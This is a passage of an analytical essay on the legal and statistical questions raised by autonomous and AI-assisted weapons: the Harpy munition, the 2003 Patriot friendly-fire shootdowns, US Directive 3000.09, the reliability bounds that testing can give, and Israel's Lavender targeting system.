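Other experts at the workshop thought the phrase could cover a class of objectives or a target group. The United States takes this view. In a 2019 submission to the Geneva talks, it argued that a commander could use an autonomous function to engage specific targets that he "did not know of" when he activated the weapon. Bruun and colleagues summarise the American position as accepting some uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike, if it keeps to its programmed target profile and a predetermined area. The Harpy nearly fits this description.

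*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) draws on the practice of war between regular armies to support the class reading. It argues that when the aim is to destroy equipment, the main task is to recognise an object as a tank, a jet or a bunker, which a weapon can do if it reliably recognises the signature of an enemy platform. The law restricts the use of such a weapon where its mistakes would be likely to hurt civilians.

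The class reading fits best with objects that are military by nature. Most workshop participants thought that autonomous weapons could identify a tank more reliably than a bridge or a public building, because a tank is always military, while a bridge becomes a target only through its location or use. A person can therefore decide hours in advance that any tank is a lawful target. The same is true of an air-defence radar, but its surroundings can change while the Harpy is circling, so this argument applies only to the choice of target, not to the number of bystanders killed.

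Defenders of the single-object reading rely on Article 51(5)(a), which makes a bombardment indiscriminate if it treats as one objective several "clearly separated and distinct military objectives" in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. They argue that if a user can't merge six radars into one objective, a weapon sent against all six is not directed at a specific one. On this view the law might forbid programming a weapon to attack several distinct targets in one mission. But because the rule applies only where civilians are concentrated, it is a good argument against sending a Harpy to hunt over a town and a weak one against doing so over empty hills.

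The law on mines also favours the class reading, since it lets soldiers lay anti-vehicle mines without knowing which vehicle will set them off. (Governments wrote those rules for weapons that stay put, however.)

The better objection to the class reading is that it has no obvious stopping point. If "any radar in this valley" is specific, someone will propose "any radar in this province", and then any military vehicle in the country for a month. The workshop's experts agreed that a specific military objective is narrower than a goal or a mission, but went no further. Without a limit on the size of the class and the area, the word "specific" rules out very little.

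Even the single-object reading would not ban the Harpy outright. If scouts have found the only radar within reach, the user can name the target before launch. But that reading would rule out the use that IAI advertises, in which the army doesn't know where the radars are.

### Six radars and a clinic

Suppose that the enemy has six radars in a valley and that a commander sends one Harpy to circle over all of it. Five of the radars stand on empty hillsides. The sixth is beside a clinic, and planners expect a strike there to kill 12 civilians. If the Harpy is equally likely to hit any of them, the average toll is

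$$\frac{5 \times 0 + 1 \times 12}{6} = 2.$$

The rule of proportionality sets no numerical limit, but suppose a reasonable commander would accept up to four civilian deaths to destroy one of these radars. The attack is lawful if it is judged at launch by the average number of deaths expected. But if it is judged by the radar the Harpy actually dives on, there is a five-in-six chance that the strike harms no civilians and a one-in-six chance that it kills three times as many as the limit allows.

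The gap widens when the commander launches more of them. Suppose each Harpy destroys a different radar.

| Harpies launched | Expected deaths | Deaths per radar | Chance of a strike beside the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 100% |

Launching all six munitions instead of one leaves the expected deaths per radar unchanged, but the strike beside the clinic goes from unlikely to certain. If the six launches count as one attack, the 12 deaths are weighed against the destruction of six radars, and leaving the whole valley without radar may be worth more than six radars destroyed separately. If each strike is a separate attack, five are lawful and the sixth kills 12 people to destroy one radar.

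So the answer depends on what counts as one attack. Article 49(1) of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", but doesn't specify where one attack ends and the next begins. The United States considers that a single firing may be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. Some of the workshop's participants replied that "every shot is an attack". Each new attack requires a new legal assessment and new precautions, so of the two views, only the American one allows a single assessment to cover many strikes.

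Bruun and colleagues' analysis gives two possible starting points for a Harpy attack. The earliest is when the activated weapon begins comparing signals with its target profile, in which case an attack may last for hours. The latest is when the weapon applies force. If the attack starts only then, nobody can assess it as it begins, so the assessment has to come beforehand. A commander could still judge each strike separately by considering every radar the Harpy might hit and asking whether striking it would be lawful. This doesn't require a person to approve each strike in real time, but it does prevent the five empty hillsides from offsetting the clinic.

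The disarmament group Article 36 has argued that the structure of the law breaks down unless an attack has some boundaries. As the example shows, a wider attack includes more harmless strikes to dilute a terrible one, so a commander could make almost any single strike acceptable by adding enough others on empty hillsides.

The average is also correct only if every radar is equally likely to attract the Harpy, and the enemy decides which ones transmit. If the crew beside the clinic thinks the clinic protects it and transmits three times as much as each of the others, the chance of a strike there might rise to three in eight. Even with every radar and patient in the same place, the average would then be 4.5 deaths, which is over the limit of four.

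In practice the commander often has a simpler solution. If she knows where the clinic is, her duty to take precautions means she should, where feasible, draw the Harpy's area to exclude that hillside. The expected toll then falls to zero, as long as the weapon attacks only inside its area, though one radar is left for another weapon. She would also need to know where the clinic is, and how many radars there are, to calculate the average of two, so a commander who can calculate it can usually avoid the clinic instead.

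### Calling off an attack

Even a sound assessment can go out of date during nine hours in the air. Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it has special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive harm. The Harop's operator can call off an attack up to the last moment, but IAI sells the Harpy as a fire-and-forget weapon.

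Several governments conclude from this duty that people must stay involved and exercise judgment while the weapon applies force. Bruun and colleagues find some support for this in the ICRC's Commentary, which says that attackers using long-range weapons often cannot see the target directly and calls for "even greater caution" in that case. A briefing from the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of IHL, goes further and says that people should actively control every individual attack, continuously or at least at frequent intervals, and limit each attack in space and time so that they can notice changes and adjust.

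Germany disagrees, and has told the Geneva talks that precautions do not "necessarily" require human intervention or physical control at all times. In its view, users can comply if they have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon, once activated, will act foreseeably and in line with the law, the rules of engagement and their own intentions. It adds that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself.

The wording gives Germany's position some support. Article 57(2)(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", while the duty to cancel is in the passive and names nobody. A machine that reliably stopped for the reasons the Protocol lists would seem to satisfy that duty, though the people who launched it would still be responsible for the result. The Harpy's abort function falls far short of this because it breaks off the attack when a radar stops transmitting, regardless of the danger to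 civilians. If patients begin arriving at the clinic while the radar is still on, the Harpy will continue its dive.

The other main question is what "becomes apparent" means. On a narrow reading, the duty arises only if somebody learns that the attack has gone wrong, and a crew with no view of the target never learns it. That reading would reward armies for not watching their targets. But a reading that requires control until impact would condemn ordinary weapons. Scharre and Horowitz note that some guided missiles can't be recalled after launch, and that a cruise missile may fly for hours while its operators have no live picture of the target. The operators rely on what the target is and on a general estimate of the civilian harm likely at that location. Few people think that this lack of control or information alone makes every such missile unlawful.

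The comparison supports the case for the Harpy only in part, because the cruise missile's planners could study one building and its neighbours, whereas the Harpy's user must account for every place in the area where a radar might switch on.

Whether limits on area and time can replace control in flight seems to depend on whether the commander can foresee what will change after launch. If the clinic opens at eight in the morning, a commander who launches at midnight can make sure that the Harpy is out of the air by then. But she cannot foresee that a column of refugees will stop for the night beside a radar on an empty hillside. Such surprises are rare over open sea or in a closed military zone, so limits may well be enough there. They are likely near a road full of people fleeing a battle, and she cannot adjust the limits after launch to account for them.

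A radio link lets an operator respond to events only if the operator can see what is happening. An abort button on the Harpy would achieve little without a camera on the weapon or surveillance from another aircraft, because the Harpy's radar receiver cannot detect refugees.

The ICRC has proposed both limits on targets, duration, area and scale for all autonomous weapons and designs that let people intervene and switch the weapon off. Workshop participants disagreed over whether existing law already requires such designs. Some argued that a state which must be able to cancel attacks has to build or buy weapons that make cancelling possible. Others regarded a fail-safe as just one characteristic that a commander considers when choosing a weapon, and thought a weapon that nobody can stop is still lawful in some limited circumstances.

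Under the second view, the commander still has a duty, because Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon. An army that owns both the Harpy and the Harop can send the Harpy where it expects no civilians and the Harop, which has an operator and a video feed, where civilians might appear. If the enemy is jamming the Harop's link, that precaution may not be feasible, and the commander has to decide whether the radar is worth attacking with a weapon she can't call back.

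## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the United States rule on autonomous weapons

A Harpy selects a radar to attack long after its crew has lost sight of the weapon. Operators of the Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence system, see each target on a screen before a missile launches, but they still shot down two aircraft from their own side during the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. A computer in the control station classifies whatever the radar detects, using criteria that engineers wrote, such as the object's flight path and whether it answers an electronic challenge. The classifier isn't a learned system. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Army air defence, describes the battery's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each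 shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, found that the automatic mode handled ambiguous cases badly, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use that mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley recalls that the Army came out of that war trusting the automatic mode more than it should have.

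In 2003 the Patriot units' job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that they had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success.

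### Three incidents

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. On a Patriot crew's screen, it appeared as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification request and got no answer. The crew fired a missile, which killed both airmen instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors, including the Patriot system's very broad criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile. The programmers had based these criteria on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent happened to meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

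Coalition aircraft carried identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers challenges automatically, so the Tornado should still have been safe. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft shared, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with another battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

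The crew had about one minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they followed the rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Two days later, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, says that he destroyed the battery, while FlightGlobal says only that he fired on its radar. Nobody was hurt. Patriot fired nothing, and the damage came from the pilot's reaction to the radar, so even a perfect forecast of Patriot's behaviour would not have been enough to predict the damage.

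After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the computer stayed in automatic mode, so that it could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. *Machine Failing* attributes such "ghost tracks" to Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found no missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

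*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that, according to the official summary, soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The summary didn't explain why two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

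### What someone could have worked out beforehand

An engineer with the classification criteria and the Tornado's flight path could have worked out on paper that the computer would classify the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile if its IFF failed. In the notation used earlier, $P(A = a^* \mid s)$ was close to 1. The British inquiry did much the same calculation after the accident, but nobody seems to have done it before the war for the published route into the base. People can predict the actions of software with written rules, but only for the situations they think to check.

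The F/A-18 shootdown was harder to foresee. The computer responded predictably to a ballistic missile track, but the radars had produced that track in error. The order to ready the launchers then caused them to fire, which the person who gave it didn't intend.

People had foreseen this kind of outcome, but the Army had not acted on their warnings. The Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted form of IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* quotes Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, as saying that operational tests had also revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected that problem nor taught operators about it. Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the later investigation told him that the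 paper had "predicted everything that happened".

These deaths were probably not violations of the law of war, because its rules on attacks protect civilians, not an army's own pilots. They matter here because the same kind of mistake can kill civilians. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down. *Machine Failing* describes one account in which the ship's software had automatically reassigned a track number, and crew members reported the airliner as descending because they were reading data from a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier.

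### How often Patriot was wrong

The two shootdowns look frequent or extremely rare depending on what one counts. The Defense Science Board reports 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, or about 2.5 million possible pairings of a flight with a unit.

| Counted against | Total | Shootdowns of friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
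| Possible pairings of a flight and a fire unit | about 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

All three figures are correct. A commander who wants to know how likely a friendly aircraft is to get home safely needs the figure for flights. An operator deciding whether to trust a missile warning needs something closer to the figure for engagements, which is far worse because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Suppose the system always recognises a real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile. Over the whole war it would report 9 real missiles and about 41 false ones, so 82% of its warnings would be false.

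The Board made a related criticism. Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, so the designers' unchanged rules were being applied under different conditions, $C$.

### What the operators could add

The Board recommended more operator involvement and control. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much, because they had little time and little information to use in overruling the computer. It attributes the problem to the way the Army bought the software. Raytheon, the main contractor, developed it in a fixed sequence that left users' feedback until the end, when changes were too difficult and expensive.

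Hawley is even more pessimistic about supervision. He argues that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it's wrong. If the crew has too little training, he writes, the system is in effect fully automated, whatever the rules about human control require. He would still keep automation, because a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot.

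The Tornado inquiry suggests a more specific remedy, which is to give crews a source of information separate from the weapon's computer. It judged that the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly if they had known more about the wider operation. An operator who has only the computer's classification can do little except agree with it or guess, so more thorough approval procedures alone would add little.

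### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued the main American rule on such weapons, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012, nine years after the shootdowns. It replaced the directive with a new version in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) finds that the new version "revises, but does not radically change" the policy, and considers it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical concerns about autonomous weapons.

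The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) binds the US armed forces as departmental policy. Its main requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing and training that provide "sufficient confidence" in how a weapon will behave. The table sorts the directive's main clauses by the kind of prediction they require.

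| What the directive requires | Kind of prediction |
|---|---|
| The weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries who take countermeasures | Action or outcome, depending on what people anticipate |
| It completes engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or else stops or asks the operator | Outcome |
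| It is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures | Outcome |
| Its interface shows which actions the operator must take and which the system will perform | Action, but only by type |
| Relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain its technology and data sources | Neither directly, though it helps with both |

No clause requires anyone to say which target the weapon will hit, or when. The clause on time and area limits when and where the weapon may operate but leaves open what happens within those limits, much as a Harpy's user does.

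It is less clear whether the words "function as anticipated" refer to what a weapon does or to what it causes. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado followed its program, since the aircraft met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile. If the clause requires only that a weapon follow its specification, that Patriot battery would have met it. The battery would have failed the requirement only if "anticipated" also covers the result, which here means that Patriot fires at missiles and not at friendly aircraft. The reference to adaptive adversaries favours this second reading, because nobody can list in advance the situations that an inventive enemy will create.

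Even the clauses on outcomes don't guarantee a lawful result. A weapon can stay within the area its commander intended and still hit a clinic there. To address this, the directive separately requires the people who authorise or operate a weapon to follow the law of war, and the Pentagon's lawyers to coordinate a legal review.

The United States rule on autonomous weapons doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. One clause requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the Defense Department expects numbers, but the clause doesn't include any.

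The United States directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon is exempt from this approval if an operator supervises it, it targets objects and not people, and it defends bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot would seem to qualify when it guards a base against ballistic missiles in automatic mode. Exempt weapons must still be tested. The directive doesn't cover mines.

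### Changes in 2026

The policy is now under pressure from several directions. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but didn't publish the new text. Bloomberg obtained it, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. According to the text, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

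According to a Spanish version of the report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in early September, so a new policy may soon replace the 2023 text, if it hasn't already. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and calls it a critical gap that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

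### What a clean test proves

Clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, put an upper bound on a weapon's failure rate $p$. As in the comparison with chess engines, the 95% bound after $n$ independent clean trials is the value of $p$ at which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

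The bound of $3/n$ holds only if there were no failures, and each failure raises it. The table gives the approximate bound and the number of trials testers would need to lower it to one in a thousand.

| Failures in $n$ trials | 95% upper bound | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/n$ | 3,000 |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ | 4,700 |
| 2 | $6.3/n$ | 6,300 |
| 5 | $10.5/n$ | 10,500 |

The 95% means that a weapon with a failure rate of one in a thousand or worse would get through 3,000 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the weapon is good enough, though people often read it that way. A weapon that fails once in 2,000 trials on average is twice as reliable as required, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure.

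Such a test can settle little when a weapon meets very many friendly aircraft, as Patriot did. If the Army had flown 3,000 friendly aircraft past its batteries before the war without an error, the bound of one in a thousand would still have allowed 41 errors in 41,000 flights. If the true rate was the one seen in the war, two shootdowns in 41,000 flights, the test would have had an 86% chance of showing no errors. Testing the error rate per pairing of a flight with a unit would be harder still, since a bound of one in a million takes three million trials without an error.

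### Testing the dangerous cases on purpose

Testers don't have to wait for rare situations to turn up by chance. If situation $k$ arises with frequency $w_k$ and the weapon fails in it with probability $p_k$, the overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k.$$

If one flight in 5,000 returns with a failed IFF and descends towards a battery, and the computer misclassifies half of those flights and no others, its overall error rate is one in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 flights would have only about a 26% chance of revealing the fault, but ten flights staged with the IFF switched off and the same descent would have a 99.9% chance.

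Here, being able to predict what a weapon will do helps establish what it will cause. Because engineers wrote Patriot's criteria, a tester could read them and see which flight paths to stage. Nobody can read a trained network that way, so testers have to guess which situations are dangerous or search for them by running the software many times. Staged tests also don't measure $w_k$, so to turn ten alarming flights into a failure rate, someone has to estimate how often IFF equipment will break in a future war.

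### Conditions the trials leave out

The 3/n rule applies only to situations that the trials sampled. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. According to *Machine Failing*, a timing error in the software grew while the computer ran continuously, until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without a restart. A tester who restarted the computer before each trial could have run 10,000 clean trials without learning anything about this failure.

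The trials must also be independent. Flying one aircraft along one route 3,000 times is closer to testing one situation than to testing 3,000. Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but the bound then applies to the simulated world, and someone has to show that the real world is similar enough for it to hold there.

The directive's requirement to test against adaptive adversaries is the hardest to meet with the 3/n rule, because an enemy who studies the weapon won't choose attacks at random, as the Go programs' defeats showed. Testers can hire people to attack the system, but the bound then covers only the attacks those people thought of. Unexpected events can cause trouble for both crews and software. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot's later software, particularly when events departed from the plan.

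Pressure to reuse old results makes this a practical problem. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, once one part of the department has cleared a system or accepted a test result, the others must use that documentation to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. The policy sensibly avoids repeating identical tests, but the same threat can appear in very different surroundings. A gun that safely shoots down drones over a desert airstrip may endanger people living around an airport, even if the drones are identical.

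### When the weapon changes after approval

A test result applies to the version that testers ran. Under the directive, the armed services must test any changes made after the initial operational testing and monitor whether changes in the system or its environment call for more tests. A modified weapon also needs new approval from senior officials if changes in its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures put it outside what they approved.

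Changes to procedures can matter as much as changes to software. In 2003 nobody altered Patriot's program between the loss of the Tornado and the loss of the F/A-18, but commanders began keeping the launchers on standby. This was a sensible precaution, introduced in the middle of a war and presumably with little time for testing. Within days, the new procedure and automatic mode together caused an accidental launch.

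The difficulty is permanent for a system that keeps learning in service, because its experience keeps changing its software. Three thousand trials without a failure support a bound of one in a thousand on the failure rate, but only for the version tested. The next version may be better or worse, and there is no general formula for how much worse one update can make it. Read literally, the duty to test any change would apply to every update. A weapon that updated itself daily would need more than a million trials a year to keep that bound, and units that learned different things would each need their own trials.

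The armed forces could let the software learn only at the factory or depot, then freeze each new version and test it before release. The 3/n rule would work normally, and each release would need 3,000 clean trials. Testers would have to be strict about failed versions, because a version that fails on average once in a thousand trials still has about a 5% chance of passing. After 14 such versions, there is an even chance that at least one has passed. Freezing also leaves the weapon out of date between releases, which is a disadvantage against an enemy who adapts every week.

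Alternatively, testers could test the learning process itself. They would let many copies learn through complete simulated deployments and count the deployments in which any copy did something unacceptable. Here $n$ is the number of deployments, so a bound of one in a thousand requires 3,000 simulated deployments without a failure. The result also assumes that the weapon will learn roughly the same things in the real deployment as in the simulated ones, but an enemy who knows the weapon is learning has a reason to feed it misleading experience.

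Results from actual use can help, but they accumulate slowly. Patriot made 11 engagements in the whole invasion. Even if all 11 had been correct, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate per engagement would have been 24%.

A more dependable bound comes from limits outside the software, like the small fuel tank described earlier. Suppose a separate device keeps the weapon inside a given area. Let $d$ be the chance that the device fails, and $q$ the chance that anyone or anything the law protects is inside the area while the weapon is active. Whatever the software has learned, an unlawful strike requires one of these two things to happen, so

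$$P(E \notin L \mid C) \leq d + q.$$

If 3,000 clean trials put $d$ below 0.1% and surveillance puts $q$ below 0.5%, the chance of an unlawful result is at most 0.6% for every version of the software. The directive's clause on time and area fits this approach, as long as the limits don't rely on the part of the weapon that learns. The approach works over an empty stretch of sea, but it would achieve little for a system like Patriot, which has to work where friendly and civilian aircraft fly and $q$ is close to 1. The Defense Science Board's suggestion of safe return corridors for coalition aircraft would similarly reduce the danger by keeping friendly aircraft out of areas where a battery might fire.

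## Lavender, a targeting system known by its error rate

A device that keeps a weapon away from civilians does not help an army find enemy fighters in a crowded city. In Gaza, the Israeli military used a program called Lavender in searching for them, and the figure most often cited about it is a 10% error rate.

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. His evidence came from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of using AI to produce targets. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, describe the method like this:

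1. The software starts from data on a few confirmed militants, such as phone locations, payments, video footage and family ties.
2. It compares everyone else in Gaza with those cases and gives each person a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resemble them.
3. Someone sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.
4. The results go into other systems that schedule attacks, which aircraft, artillery or ground troops then carry out.

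Rehak, a computer scientist, calls the technique positive-unlabelled learning. The training data contains some confirmed militants and many people whose status is unknown. Because it contains no confirmed civilians, engineers can't calculate directly from it how often the software wrongly marks a civilian as a militant, so someone has to check the results by hand.

Lavender recommended targets to people and did not fire, so it isn't an autonomous weapon system. The dispute is over how much judgment those people added to its recommendations. According to officers Abraham interviewed, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. About two weeks into the war, the army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending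 about 20 seconds on each name, only to check that it belonged to a man. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days.

The officers said that the army usually bombed the marked men at home, at night, with their families present, because home was the easiest place to find them. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked when they went home.

### The military's denial

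The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In an explanation of its data tools, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence on members of armed groups. Under its rules, an analyst may not identify someone as a target only because the database includes him. An intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides on each strike after a separate assessment of the harm to civilians. In its reply to the Guardian, with which +972 had shared the officers' accounts, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This denial is hard to reconcile with the reported score for resemblance to known militants.

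The argument resumed in September 2026 over *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In it, Abraham and Szor explain that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities. The IDF objected that nobody could verify who the interviewees were. The filmmakers say they verified the identities and that Guardian editors had access to the underlying material, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026).

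After a representative had watched the whole film, the military emphasised a different objection. It claimed that the interviewees usually knew only the early intelligence stages and not the planning and approval that follow, Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*. A military source in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* listed five stages: intelligence, planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation, and reassessment as new information arrives.

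More review stages reduce mistaken identifications only if someone at a later stage checks again whether the person is a fighter. The military source says the legal advisers review the intelligence, but the officers Abraham interviewed say nobody had to look at it closely in the first weeks of the war.

Both sides agree that Lavender exists, that staff use it to cross-reference intelligence about militants, and that people approve the strikes. Nobody has published the sample check, the threshold or the list, so the figures of 37,000, 90% and 20 seconds come only from unnamed officers. Woodcock and Rehak's account draws on the same journalism, so it is not independent confirmation. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* relied on a classified Israeli database, but its figure covers the whole campaign and can't show how often Lavender marked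 the wrong person.

### What the 10% is a share of

If the officers are right, the army had an outcome prediction that 90% of the people on the list would be militants. As with the Patriot shootdowns, how good that prediction is depends on what the percentage measures.

Suppose software screens 100,000 people, 5% of whom are fighters, and correctly classifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians. It correctly marks 4,750 people as fighters, but it also marks 5% of the 95,000 civilians, or another 4,750 people. Half of the people it marks are therefore civilians, even though it classifies 95% of people correctly.

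In general, if a share $b$ of the people screened are fighters and the software is right about each group with probability $a$, the share of marked people who are fighters is

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}.$$

The table gives this share for software that is right 95% of the time.

| Fighters among the people screened | Fighters among the people marked |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
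| 50% | 95% |

The base rate is the share of fighters among the people screened, and the software can't change it. The rate is low when an army screens a whole population.

The reported check on Lavender avoids this problem because staff sampled only people the program had already marked. If 90% of them were militants, then about 10% of everyone marked, or 3,700 of the 37,000, were marked wrongly, whatever the base rate. A sample of several hundred leaves some uncertainty. With 300 names, for instance, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 93%, so the list would contain between about 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names. Gaza had roughly 2.3 million inhabitants, so 3,700 wrong names would be about one civilian in 600. A spokesman could therefore truthfully say either that the program was wrong about 10% of the people it marked or that it was right about 99.8% of civilians.

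The 90% also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They reportedly looked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza as well as fighting Israel, but the legal test is narrower. The IDF told the Guardian that a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or takes a direct part in hostilities. Unnamed sources, whom Fortune (2024) could not verify, said Lavender's training data included civil defence workers, who rescue people and put out fires. If the checkers counted such people as correct results, the share of lawful targets was below 90%, and checking a larger sample would not have shown this.

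The figure also applies to only one threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more targets, but the people it adds resemble known militants less than those already on the list do. If a lower threshold added 10,000 names to the 37,000 and four in ten of them were civilians, the accuracy of the whole list would fall only from 90% to 84%.

### Errors with a common cause

Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on the advice of a system with a 10% error rate. If the errors are independent, it should expect about 10 wrong strikes and will almost never see more than 20. Now suppose instead that every error has the same cause, a corrupted phone register, and there is a 10% chance the system is using the corrupted version. Then either all 100 strikes hit the wrong people or none do.

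| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong strikes | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no wrong strikes | about 1 in 38,000 | 90% |
| Chance of more than 20 | about 1 in 1,200 | 10% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | practically zero | 10% |

Both systems have an error rate of 10%, but a commander who relies on the second is taking a one-in-ten risk of a catastrophe. She can't tell from the error rate alone which system she has.

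Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. One of Abraham's officers, whom Common Dreams quotes, said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a suspect had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. A cause like this doesn't spoil every strike at once, but it makes the error rate rise and fall with events. Suppose that 5% of the marked people who kept their phones are civilians, and 55% of those using a phone that used to belong to someone else. If 10% of the phones have changed hands, the overall error rate is

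$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 55\% = 10\%.$$

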